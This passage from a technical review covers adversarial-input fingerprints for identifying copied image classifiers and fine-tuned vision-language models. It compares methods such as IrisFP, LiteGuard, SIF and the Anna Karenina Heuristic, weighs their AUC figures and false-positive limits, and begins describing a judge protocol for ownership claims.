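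| Quantiles for m and L | Usable fingerprints | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used the 0.5/0.5 setting, which takes the median for both values. About half of the independent models in the estimate then have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, so the guarantee doesn't cover the fingerprints the researchers used. The lower limit also assumes that the target's lead grows linearly, which is only approximately true. The formula is still useful for choosing inputs, since stretch factors set at either limit alone gave a lower AUC than those inside the range.

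With these settings, the method had an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on MNIST and 0.926 on PROTEINS, a set of protein structures represented as graphs. The CIFAR-10 copies with changed weights were easy to detect, with an AUC of 1.000 for pruning, 0.979 for fine-tuning and 0.983 for adversarial training.

Distilled copies were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.756 on CIFAR-10 and 0.596 on CIFAR-100. At one reported threshold for CIFAR-10, the test detected 80% of distilled copies but also flagged 22% of independent models, far too many to support an accusation. A distilled network starts from new weights, so its logits may differ from the source model's much more than those of a fine-tuned copy. A stretch factor big enough to allow for a large difference would also move the input to where independent models make the same error.

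### Reducing the number of models to train

*LiteGuard*, also from March 2026 and by the same four researchers, uses snapshots from training to reduce the number of networks the owner has to train. At minimum, the owner needs the source model, one independently trained network and snapshots of both. For CIFAR-100, the snapshots came from every 20th training pass between 400 and 600.

The inputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they don't have to cause a wrong label. The owner adjusts each input x together with a small "verifier", which turns a model's output y into a score between 0 and 1:

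v(y) = σ(w · y).

The vector w contains one adjustable weight for each number in the output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for the source model and its copies or snapshots, and towards 0 for independent models. The loss weights the two groups equally. To test a suspect model, the owner averages the scores from 100 inputs and compares the average with a threshold.

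The method still compares the two families, but it does so while training each input instead of selecting from finished candidates. It doesn't need class labels, so it also works for networks that predict a quantity or generate data.

Training each pair of input and verifier separately limits overfitting because each pair has few adjustable numbers. For a CIFAR-100 model, a pair has 3,072 pixel values and 100 verifier weights. MetaV trains all its inputs together, and 100 inputs of that size have 307,200 pixel values, in addition to the weights of its larger verifier network. On CIFAR-100, replacing the small verifiers with MetaV's network reduced the AUC from 0.936 to 0.809. Giving MetaV the small verifiers raised its AUC from 0.676 to 0.793.

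The researchers tested the cheapest form on five tasks, with 91 derived and 100 independent models for each:

| Task | AUC, *LiteGuard* | AUC, MetaV |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 0.936 | 0.676 |
| Predicting a protein property | 0.902 | 0.824 |
| Generating housing data | 0.977 | 0.783 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.803 | 0.598 |
| Generating weather sequences | 0.971 | 0.854 |

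MetaV also had only one trained model per family in this comparison, although it was designed to use many more. The results show how each method performs with very few trained models.

Results for distilled copies were again mixed, with an AUC of 0.991 on both generation tasks but 0.786 on CIFAR-100, 0.645 on molecular properties and 0.534 on the protein property, barely better than guessing. The version of the method that needs the least compute uses no distilled copies in training, so it doesn't select for inputs that still work after distillation.

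The CIFAR-100 results do not establish which of the three 2026 designs is best, because none of the studies tested any two of them on the same suspect models. With a ResNet-18 as the source model, the AUC was 0.936 for *LiteGuard*, 0.916 for *IrisFP* and 0.893 for the analytical method. ADV-TRA, the baseline in all three studies, scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on that dataset, so changing the test models alone can shift an AUC by about as much as these designs differ.

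## Adversarial images that identify fine-tuned vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It usually has a vision encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector between them. It has no fixed set of classes, so the owner can choose almost any sentence as the target answer, and an independent model is very unlikely to produce that sentence by accident. Independent classifiers often matched conferrable fingerprints, but if independent vision-language models almost never match, a suspect that matches on 30% of the images stands out.

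These models are too large for ensemble-based generation, which took 36 small networks for CIFAR-10. In *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026), each fine-tuned copy of a model with about seven billion weights took 3 to 10 hours to produce on an H100, a data-centre processor. Training an independent model from scratch would take far more processor time.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* that few developers train a vision-language model from scratch. Most reuse existing components, which makes it harder to tell copies from independent models. For instance, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B contain the same language model, although neither derives from the other. The paper tests seven fingerprints designed for text-only models on five pairs of separately developed models with the same or similar language models. Six of the seven gave nearly every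 pair a similarity above 0.94, where 1 means identical.

The typical copy in this research is a fine-tuned version of a model whose weights anyone can download. In May 2024 a Stanford team announced Llama3-V, a vision-language model they said they could train for $500. The developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, reported on Hugging Face that Llama3-V ran on their code once they had renamed its parameters. Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters, an unannounced ability that the developers had trained into their own model using private data. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the two models made identical mistakes. The developers could inspect Llama3-V's weights, but an owner who can only query a suspected copy needs images that reliably cause such shared mistakes.

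### Optimising an image while the weights change

In *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary photograph and a question and answer that are unlikely to appear together in anyone's training data, such as "Detecting copyright." and "ICLR Conference." They adjust the photograph's pixels until the source model responds to the question with that answer.

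The loss L is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), where p is the probability that the model gives each token. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, L is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. An image that only minimises this loss on the source model tends to fail after fine-tuning, because it depends too closely on the exact weights. Wang and colleagues therefore change the weights as well. Each step makes two updates:

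Θ ← Θ + β · clip(∇_Θ L)

x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓ L)

The first update changes the weights Θ of a working copy to make the chosen answer less likely, and the second changes the pixels x to make it more likely. The constants β and α set the step sizes, and clipping limits how fast the weights change so that changes to the image can still offset them. After 1,000 steps, the owner keeps the image and discards the altered weights, so the published model is unchanged.

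By then the image has been optimised against a long series of slightly different networks, which replace the ensemble of derived models. They are an imperfect substitute because the simulated changes all push the model away from one answer, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model on paintings changes its weights for unrelated reasons. Still, the direction of the changes matters. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the weights instead, the images worked on far fewer fine-tuned models.

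The method does not use an ensemble of independent models or a substitute for one, so its loss does not penalise images that also work on unrelated models. The owner relies on the answer being rare and on adversarial images transferring poorly between vision-language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested over 40 such models and found successful transfer only from large ensembles of models very similar to the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that adversarial text can transfer, and attributes the images' failure to the way they act on a model's internal representations, which differ between models.

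### Match rates after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues combined 200 photographs with five question-answer pairs to make 1,000 test queries for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on each of six datasets: general questions about photographs (V7W), questions about text in pictures (ST-VQA and TextVQA), descriptions of paintings (PaintingForm), mathematics problems (MathV360k) and drawings of molecules (ChEBI-20). One copy had full fine-tuning and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

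The match rate is the share of queries for which a model gives the chosen answer or an equivalent one. After full fine-tuning, it averaged 52%, ranging from 36% for the mathematics model to 63% for the paintings model. The average was 16% for images made with random noise in the weights and 2% for ordinary adversarial images. LoRA copies matched slightly more often than fully fine-tuned ones, at 55%. None of the five unrelated models gave a chosen answer, not even LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family.

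The choice of question mattered almost as much as the fine-tuning data. On LoRA copies, the question "Please stop." with the answer "I'm playing games." averaged a match rate of 72%, while "Describe the image." with "I won't tell." averaged 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training includes few questions like the first, so the models have learned no strong default response that the image must override. The images also need fairly large perturbations. For one question, the match rate on molecule models was zero when each pixel could change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. It rose to 19% with a limit of 8 levels and 58% with 16, the limit used in the main tests.

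In *Echoes of Ownership*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the LoRA experiment on five of the six datasets and found that parameter-learning images had a much smaller advantage over ordinary adversarial images. The average match rate for parameter-learning images was 38%, compared with 53% in the original results for the same datasets. For ordinary images it was 20% instead of 3%. The advantage shrank from about 50 percentage points to 17. Both studies fine-tuned with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so those settings do not explain the difference.

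Xia and colleagues then added a second objective, which makes the image resemble the target sentence in the features of a CLIP-like module, the part of the model that matches pictures with text. Fine-tuning changes these features only slightly. Using both objectives raised the average to 53% on the same LLaVA copies and still produced no matches on four unrelated models.

### Fingerprints in ordinary-looking answers

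A thief can spot these images because the answers they produce have nothing to do with the picture, as when the model is asked to describe a skier and replies with the name of a conference. In an attack by Zhao and colleagues, the thief runs a small, unrelated vision-language model beside the stolen one and compares their answers. If the two answers share too few words, or if the question looks like gibberish, the thief's service returns the small model's answer.

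This filter reduced the match rate of parameter-learning images to 7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The small model increased computation by about 14%, and the filter flagged fewer than 5% of normal queries. The questions alone would not have revealed the test, because their wording was as predictable as that of ordinary users' questions.

*SIF*, from April 2026, therefore places the fingerprint in the choice of words within a normal answer. It borrows a technique for watermarking text. A secret key marks half of the model's vocabulary as "green". If the model favours green words as it writes, the text still reads normally but contains more of them than chance would produce. For an answer of T tokens with G green ones, the test computes

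z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

With 70 green tokens out of 100, z is 20/5 = 4, or four standard deviations above chance.

Normally the watermark needs control over how the model picks its words, and a thief won't add the owner's watermark. *SIF* transfers the preference to the picture instead. The owner first asks the source model to describe a photograph while artificially favouring green words, and records the answer. Next, the owner adjusts the photograph so that the same model, now running normally, gives a similar answer. The loss has two equally weighted parts:

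L = 0.5 · L_green + 0.5 · L_answer.

L_green is the average of −log(the total probability of green tokens), counting only the 50 most likely tokens at each position so that the image does not make strange words more likely. L_answer is the average of −log(the probability of each token in the recorded answer), which keeps the description on topic.

To prepare the image for fine-tuning, the owner runs the model twice at each step. The first run finds the small shift in the model's internal activations that would most increase the loss, and the second applies this shift while the owner updates the image. This resembles Wang and colleagues' approach, except that it disturbs the activations instead of the weights. On LLaVA, this technique raised match rates by 3 to 9 percentage points, but most of the robustness was present without it. Making one image takes about six minutes on an H100, so making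 200 one after another takes roughly 20 hours.

The filter barely affected these fingerprints, whose match rates remained at 86% on LLaVA and 85% on Qwen. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to identify suspicious exchanges, it flagged 4% of those using these fingerprints and 86% of those using parameter-learning images. *UMMF*, a 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues, also does not rely on fixed answers. It examines how strongly a model has memorised similar samples.

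*SIF* also had higher match rates than parameter-learning images on every modified model in the main comparison:

| Change to the source model | LLaVA-1.5-7B, parameter-learning | LLaVA-1.5-7B, *SIF* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, parameter-learning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *SIF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 79% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 40% | 49% | 76% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on V7W | 29% | 52% | 61% | 71% |
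| Fine-tuning on TextVQA | 25% | 59% | 35% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on MathV360k | 37% | 49% | 24% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning on PaintingForm | 49% | 67% | 32% | 47% |

The researchers also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which are closer to what an owner would encounter in practice. On LlavaMix, a LLaVA copy retrained on a large collection of instructions, *SIF* matched on 31% of queries and parameter-learning images matched on none.

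These percentages are not directly comparable, because a *SIF* match is easier to get by chance. About half of the words in any text are green, whereas an unrelated model would almost never answer "ICLR Conference". Zhao and colleagues therefore set each query's threshold at the highest z reached by any model in a group of unrelated models. No model in that group can exceed the threshold, so the procedure guarantees that there are no false matches among them.

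A new unrelated model could exceed the thresholds. The study lists four unrelated models for each source model. If only those four set the thresholds, a comparable fifth would outscore all four on about one query in five, which is not far below the 31% for LlavaMix. Using more unrelated models would lower the one-in-five rate, and an owner can download them instead of training them.

### Pruning, merging and recompressed images

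Wang and colleagues pruned the smallest 10% of weights in the language part of their fully fine-tuned models, which lowered match rates from 53–71% to 38–49%. Results for heavier pruning conflict. Zhao and colleagues removed 20% of the weights from LLaVA's attention and feed-forward layers, and the match rate fell to 11% for parameter-learning images and 30% for *SIF*. Xia and colleagues measured match rates of 24–42% for parameter-learning images on models that had been both fine-tuned and pruned by 20%.

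Only Xia and colleagues tested merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. They merged a copy of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on V7W with copies fine-tuned on other datasets. Parameter-learning images matched on 49% to 63% of queries after simple averaging, and on 40% to 55% after TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. The match rates for the averaged models were about the same as the average for their two parent models, or higher. Both parents came from the source model, so averaging them partly cancels their separate changes and can bring the weights closer to the original. Xia and colleagues did not test merges with a model of another origin.

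Changing the uploaded picture is easier for a thief than changing the model. Wang and colleagues' images still worked after moderate noise and blurring, though their match rate on the ST-VQA model fell from 64% to between 38% and 50%. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, JPEG compression at quality 85 or resizing to 224 by 224 pixels reduced the match rate to zero. *SIF* kept a match rate of 18% after compression and 23% after resizing. A service might compress or resize images just to save bandwidth, so the fingerprint could fail even if no one tried to remove it.

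### Copies trained on the model's answers

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested distillation into a new model. In their experiments, the thief starts from the source model's weights, so it is unknown whether their images would identify a student model trained only on the source model's answers. Classifier fingerprints have sometimes survived this kind of copying, but those copies had the same short list of output labels as the original classifiers.

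Results may be worse here because a student starts from different weights, and the answers it learns from are unlikely to include any replies to the secret images. But a student that uses the same vision encoder as the source model might respond to some of those images.

The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who distilled each of four vision-language models into each of four smaller ones using four datasets, producing 64 students. Seven existing fingerprinting methods identified the students no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, but none used adversarial images. Their own method, DistillTrace, measures the probability the source model assigns to a suspect model's answers, compared with answers from unrelated models. It reached an AUC of 0.85 and caught 33% of the students at a 1% false positive rate.

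Anthropic's 2026 allegations also concerned distillation, and its Claude models have no public weights to fine-tune. In such a dispute, a suspect model could be a copy even if none of the owner's adversarial images worked on it.

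## How well copies and independent models have been separated

Both founding studies reported perfect or nearly perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.0 for conferrable examples and 0.63 for the boundary-point method IPGuard, using 100 inputs for each. IPGuard's inputs fooled copies only slightly more often than independent models (17.6% versus 16.3% of the time). For universal perturbations, Peng and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.98 or 1.0, depending on the dataset.

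Other researchers who tested these fingerprints mostly got lower figures, using harder kinds of copies and usually more models. The AUC of 1.0 for conferrable examples covers only one kind of copy, networks retrained on the source model's labels. It was measured on "ten unseen" copies and independent models, which could mean ten of each or ten in total. The calculations below assume ten of each, the more favourable reading.

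### What a test on ten models can prove

Suppose a fingerprint wrongly flags a share p of all independent models. The chance that it flags none of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten models, p is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. A fingerprint that produces no false matches on ten independently trained models could still misidentify about one in four others as copies.

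| Independent models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Peng and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 using 35 independent models, so their result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 8.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 independent models.

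Ten copies and ten independent models are still enough to show that a fingerprint's scores are related to copying. If they were unrelated, the chance of all ten copies outscoring all ten independent models would be 1 in 184,756. The original result is therefore good evidence that copies inherit errors, but it does little to show that false accusations are rare, because it covers only ten independent models.

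The limits in the table also hold only if the researchers fixed the threshold before testing the models. An AUC of 1.0 means only that some threshold separates the two groups, and a threshold chosen afterwards to fit ten models may not suit an eleventh. The models must also be a random sample of the suspects an owner might face. In *IrisFP*, the 120 independent models are 20 versions of each of six architectures. If false alarms depended entirely on architecture, these models would count as only six observations, and the limit after a test with no false alarms would rise from 2.5% to 39%. The real limit would lie somewhere in between, because networks with the same architecture also differ in other ways.

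### How similar independent models are

Independent CIFAR-10 models matched the source model on more than half of a fingerprint made of conferrable examples with pixel changes of up to 0.025. This suggests that Yang and colleagues' premise, that decision boundaries are highly specific to each model even when models learn from the same dataset, is only partly true.

To find out why, Lukas and colleagues counted how often each original label turned into each target label. The most common pairs were similar classes, such as cat to dog, car to truck, and the reverse. Any network that misclassifies a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than "ship", whoever trained it. The researchers suggest that this raises the chance level from 10% towards 50% for many inputs.

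The study balanced the fingerprint so that each target label appeared about equally often, but this doesn't solve the problem, because most of the images with the target "dog" can still be cats. An owner could instead keep only unusual pairs, such as cats that the source model labels "ship", because independent models should repeat those errors less often. Such examples may be harder to find, though, and the study did not test this selection.

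Training data is the other part of the explanation. Independent models trained on CINIC, the larger dataset with the same ten classes, agreed with the source model much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. Copies extracted with CINIC pictures, by contrast, agreed with it more often than those extracted with CIFAR-10 pictures, despite being 2.16 percentage points less accurate. The gap between copies and independent models is therefore wider when the other party uses different data from the owner's. Copies are hardest to distinguish when the owner trained on a public dataset, because honest competitors probably used it too.

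The data-overlap test by Peng and colleagues seems to contradict this, since independent Fashion-MNIST models did not score as more similar to the source model when they shared more of its training pictures. But even the models with no overlap were trained on the same dataset, with the same kinds of pictures in the same format. Switching from CIFAR-10 to CINIC changes the kind of picture, which may matter more than whether two networks saw the same individual pictures. Peng and colleagues also trained their encoder to push independent models' scores towards zero, which could hide a small effect of overlap.

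Architecture and accuracy matter as well. Lukas and colleagues compared copies and independent models of the same architecture on 100 classes from ImageNet32, where the source model's accuracy was 55.7%:

| Architecture | Agreement, copy | Agreement, independent | Gap in points | Accuracy, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 | 54.1% |
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 | 55.0% |
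| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 | 56.0% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 | 59.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 | 62.9% |

Within each architecture, the least similar copy and the most similar independent model are at least 36 points apart. Across architectures, the gap shrinks to 15 points, between a VGG19 copy and an independent MobileNetV2. An owner who knew the suspect's architecture could set a better threshold, but an interface normally does not reveal it.

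The independent models that agreed most with the source model were also the most accurate. If that held in general, more accurate independent models would be harder to tell from copies. Five networks are too few to establish this, and the differences in architecture could explain the pattern just as well.

### The 2026 retest

*IrisFP* includes a much larger test of universal perturbations than the original test. The researchers trained 11 source models: a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet-V2 on each of five datasets, and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on Tiny-ImageNet. For each source model, they made 120 derived models, 20 with each of six methods: fine-tuning, pruning, distillation, adversarial training, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and adding noise followed by fine-tuning. They compared these with 120 independent models and allowed every fingerprint 200 queries.

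The table gives the average AUC over five runs. The "natural errors" column is for adversarial examples made from pictures that the source model already misclassifies.

| Source model | IPGuard | Universal perturbations | ADV-TRA | Natural errors | *IrisFP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.675 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.916 |
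| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.845 | 0.765 | 0.940 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.471 | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.726 | 0.812 | 0.767 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.821 | 0.749 | 0.824 | 0.860 | 0.936 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.867 | 0.937 |
| MobileNet-V2, Fashion-MNIST | 0.607 | 0.816 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.963 |
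| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 0.634 | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.876 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.692 | 0.806 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.934 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.806 | 0.887 |

Universal perturbations scored between 0.72 and 0.84, far below the 0.98 to 1.0 of the original study. *IrisFP* scored highest on all 11 source models, at 0.85 to 0.96. Even in its best result, for the MobileNet-V2 trained on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy at the best threshold was about 0.937, so the test misclassified about 15 of the 240 models. If half of those errors were false positives, it wrongly flagged seven or eight independent models as copies.

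The table's overall AUC of 0.721 for universal perturbations on the Fashion-MNIST ResNet-18 may be a transcription error. IPGuard has exactly the same AUC for that model, and the same standard deviation of 0.061. Each of the six copying methods contributes 20 of the 120 copies, so the overall AUC should be close to the average of the AUCs for each method, but for universal perturbations that average is 0.79. On the other ten source models, the average and the published figure differ by less than 0.05.

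The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of copies. The *IrisFP* supplement gives these results for distillation and adversarial training:

| Source model | Distilled, universal | Distilled, *IrisFP* | Adversarially trained, universal | Adversarially trained, *IrisFP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.526 | 0.712 | 0.412 | 0.978 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
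| MobileNet-V2, Fashion-MNIST | 0.658 | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.960 |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 0.668 | 0.683 | 0.544 | 0.577 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.633 | 0.863 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.762 | 0.939 |

Universal perturbations did much better on the MobileNet-V2 copies made by fine-tuning alone or pruning alone, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.99. Distillation was difficult for every method. *IrisFP* scored 0.712 on distilled copies of the CIFAR-10 MobileNet-V2, while adversarial examples made from natural errors scored 0.885.

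With a ResNet-18 source model, universal perturbations had an AUC of 0.722 for distilled CIFAR-10 copies, 0.346 for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies, and 0.455 for distilled Tiny-ImageNet copies. With 20 copies and 120 independent models, the AUC of a useless test varies by chance by about 0.07 around 0.5. The 0.455 result is therefore no different from guessing, while 0.346 suggests that the adversarially trained copies score lower than independent models.

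ADV-TRA, the method based on chains of pictures, did even worse on the same adversarially trained copies. Its AUC was 0.025, meaning that almost every copy scored below almost every independent model. But honest developers also use adversarial training, so a low score is not evidence of copying.

*IrisFP* scored 0.929 on these copies, partly because it used adversarially trained copies to select its fingerprints. Its AUC for adversarially trained copies of the ResNet-18 was lower on other datasets, at 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.704 on MNIST. Universal perturbations reached 0.946 on MNIST.

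*IrisFP* reports its own runs of the rival methods and gives few details of how universal perturbations were set up. Its limit of 200 queries allows only one universal-perturbation fingerprint, while Peng and colleagues recommend up to 20 for a verdict. The supplement mentions the encoder but not the models used to train it. If the encoder was trained only on extracted copies, as in the founding study, its training data included no pruned or adversarially trained copies.

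These differences could explain part of the drop. More queries would make each model's score more precise, which might raise an AUC of 0.75. An AUC of 0.346 means that the scores usually rank independent models above copies, and averaging over more fingerprints would only measure that wrong order more precisely. A better encoder might correct the order if the perturbed outputs still contain evidence of the copying.

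### Ordinary mistakes as a fingerprint

Godinot and colleagues use a much simpler test that needs no perturbations. They take ordinary pictures that the source model gets wrong and check whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. The test relies on good models sharing their correct answers while each makes mistakes of its own. They call it the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike and unhappy ones differing.

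The method comes with a guarantee. An exact copy always gives the same answers, so the test always flags it. For any other suspect, let a be the source model's accuracy, b the suspect's accuracy and δ the share of ordinary pictures on which their answers differ. When the source model is right and the two differ, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most 1 − b of all pictures. At least δ − (1 − b) of the pictures must therefore be ones where the source model is wrong and the suspect answers differently. The source model is wrong on 1 − a of all pictures, so

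share of the source model's errors that the suspect does not repeat ≥ (δ − (1 − b)) / (1 − a).

For instance, if the source model is 90% accurate, the suspect is 92% accurate and they differ on 12% of pictures, the bound is (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.10 = 40%. The two models are therefore at least three times as likely to differ on a picture that the source model misclassifies as on a randomly chosen one.

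If the two models differed on only 8% of pictures, the guaranteed bound would be zero, and an independent model could repeat all of the source model's errors. The formula also does not cover altered copies. The owner still needs to test unrelated models to choose a threshold.

Godinot and colleagues compared this heuristic with four existing fingerprints and with random pictures, using two existing collections of copies and unrelated models. ModelReuse covers photographs of dogs and flowers, and SACBench uses CIFAR-10. They did not test conferrable examples or universal perturbations, so their results are only indirect evidence about the founding methods.

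IPGuard and ModelDiff use adversarial inputs. SAC (Guan et al., 2022) can use natural inputs that the model misclassifies, and ZestOfLIME uses many variations of each image. The table gives the share of copies caught with 100 queries at a 5% false positive rate, where random guessing would catch 5%.

| How the copy was made | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Random pictures | ZestOfLIME | SAC | Anna Karenina |
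|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantisation | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer learning | 100% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 94% | 94% | 71% | 86% | 92% | 91% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 64% | 59% | 46% | 74% | 81% | 78% |
| Extraction from top labels | 12% | 14% | 7% | 38% | 59% | 46% |
| Adversarial extraction from top labels | 2% | 16% | 6% | 29% | 100% | 92% |

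Fine-tuned copies are easy to detect, since even random pictures identify all of them. Of the copies extracted from top labels, the two methods that use adversarial inputs detect 12% and 14%, while the two that use natural errors detect 46% and 59%.

A likely reason is that the thief's training pictures resemble the owner's ordinary pictures, so the copy learns the source model's mistakes on them. The copy has had no training examples near an adversarial input, so its boundary there depends more on its own training. This would also explain the last row, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small perturbations but leaves the source model's mistaken labels of ordinary pictures in the training data.

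The owner can also find natural errors without computing gradients, and the test queries look like normal traffic because the pictures are unmodified. But the owner cannot make more of these errors on demand. A model with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 errors on a test set of 10,000 pictures, while one with 99% accuracy makes only 100. Some of these errors will also be poor evidence, because many good models will give the same "wrong" answer if a picture is ambiguous or the dataset's label for it is wrong.

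The two approaches can also be combined. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from misclassified pictures, the share of copies it caught on ModelReuse rose by about ten percentage points. The "natural errors" column in the *IrisFP* comparison gives results for a combination of this type, not for the plain heuristic.

### Why the figures disagree

The figures for CIFAR-10 show how much an AUC can change when somebody else runs the test:

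| Fingerprint | AUC in its designers' test | AUC in other researchers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conferrable examples | 1.0 | 0.52 to 1.00, depending on the kind of copy (Guan and colleagues) |
| Universal perturbations | 1.0 | 0.73 and 0.75 (*IrisFP*) |
| ADV-TRA | 1.0 | 0.80 and 0.82 (*IrisFP*), 0.88 (Yang and colleagues) |

Across four studies, IPGuard's AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, so a 0.1 difference in AUC between two methods from separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

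The mix of copies tested has the largest measurable effect on the reported separation. For the CIFAR-10 MobileNet-V2 in the *IrisFP* supplement, universal perturbations had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.92 for the four kinds of copies made by pruning or fine-tuning, 0.53 for distilled copies and 0.41 for adversarially trained ones. With the same fingerprint and source model, the average AUC would be 0.89 in a study of only the first four kinds, 0.47 in a study of only the last two in equal numbers, and 0.75 in a study of all six.

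Even copies of the same general type can differ in how easily they are told apart from independent models. Peng and colleagues made all their main test copies by extraction and got an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while the distilled ResNet-18 copies in *IrisFP* gave 0.72. The extraction attack used by Peng and colleagues queries the source model with adversarial examples as well as natural images. The adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundaries, so the copy learns from the source model's answers where those boundaries run. A thief who sends only natural images learns less about the boundaries and may produce a copy that is harder to identify with adversarial inputs.

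The choice of independent models also affects the results. Godinot and colleagues measured how often pairs of models disagreed on the source model's errors. These rates separated copies from unrelated models fairly well in SACBench but overlapped widely in ModelReuse. SAC and the Anna Karenina Heuristic showed most of their advantage on SACBench, which SAC's designers had built. Godinot and colleagues conclude that SACBench's models are especially well suited to SAC.

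*IrisFP* has a similar gap in its transformer test. The source model started from public pretrained weights, but all 120 independent models were convolutional networks trained from scratch. The test included no models independently adapted from the same pretrained transformer, which would probably be harder to distinguish from copies.

Adding queries improves separation only up to a point. For one source model, the AUC of *IrisFP* rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, and increasing to 800 added less than 0.01. Godinot and colleagues found that ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Both methods make comparisons among a model's answers to different pictures, and the researchers suspect that adding pictures makes the results similar for all models.

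Finally, the studies report different measures, which can make similar results look contradictory. For IPGuard, Lukas and colleagues measured an AUC of about 0.63 on retrained copies, while Godinot and colleagues found that it caught 12% of copies extracted from top labels at a 5% false positive rate. These two results are roughly equivalent if the scores of copies and independent models follow normal distributions of equal width. Under the same assumption, the AUC of 0.893 that *IrisFP* reached for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, among the best recent results, would mean catching only about 54% of copies at that false positive rate.

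## When the fingerprint accuses an innocent model

In the false alarms discussed so far, the owner followed the method honestly and an independent model happened to match. A dishonest owner can also choose inputs that fool other people's models and present the matches as proof of theft. Most fingerprint designs do not account for this. *IrisFP* and *UniReFP* (2026), a design for vision models that a thief might adapt to a new task, both leave verification to the owner, so an accused company would have to trust the owner's account of how the fingerprint was made.

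### A protocol with a judge

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure involving an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser gives the judge the source model and a trigger set, which is a list of inputs with the answers a copy should give. For the methods in this report, the trigger set is the fingerprint. The researchers surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes, including conferrable examples, and found that all fit this procedure.

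The accuser also has to submit a commitment, a short code computed from the accuser's identity, the model and the trigger set. The code reveals none of these, but it no longer fits if the accuser later changes any of them. The accuser publishes it with a timestamp, for instance on a public bulletin board. The judge accepts the claim only if four conditions hold:

- The source model gives the listed wrong answers on more than a share T of the trigger set.
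- The suspect model does so too.
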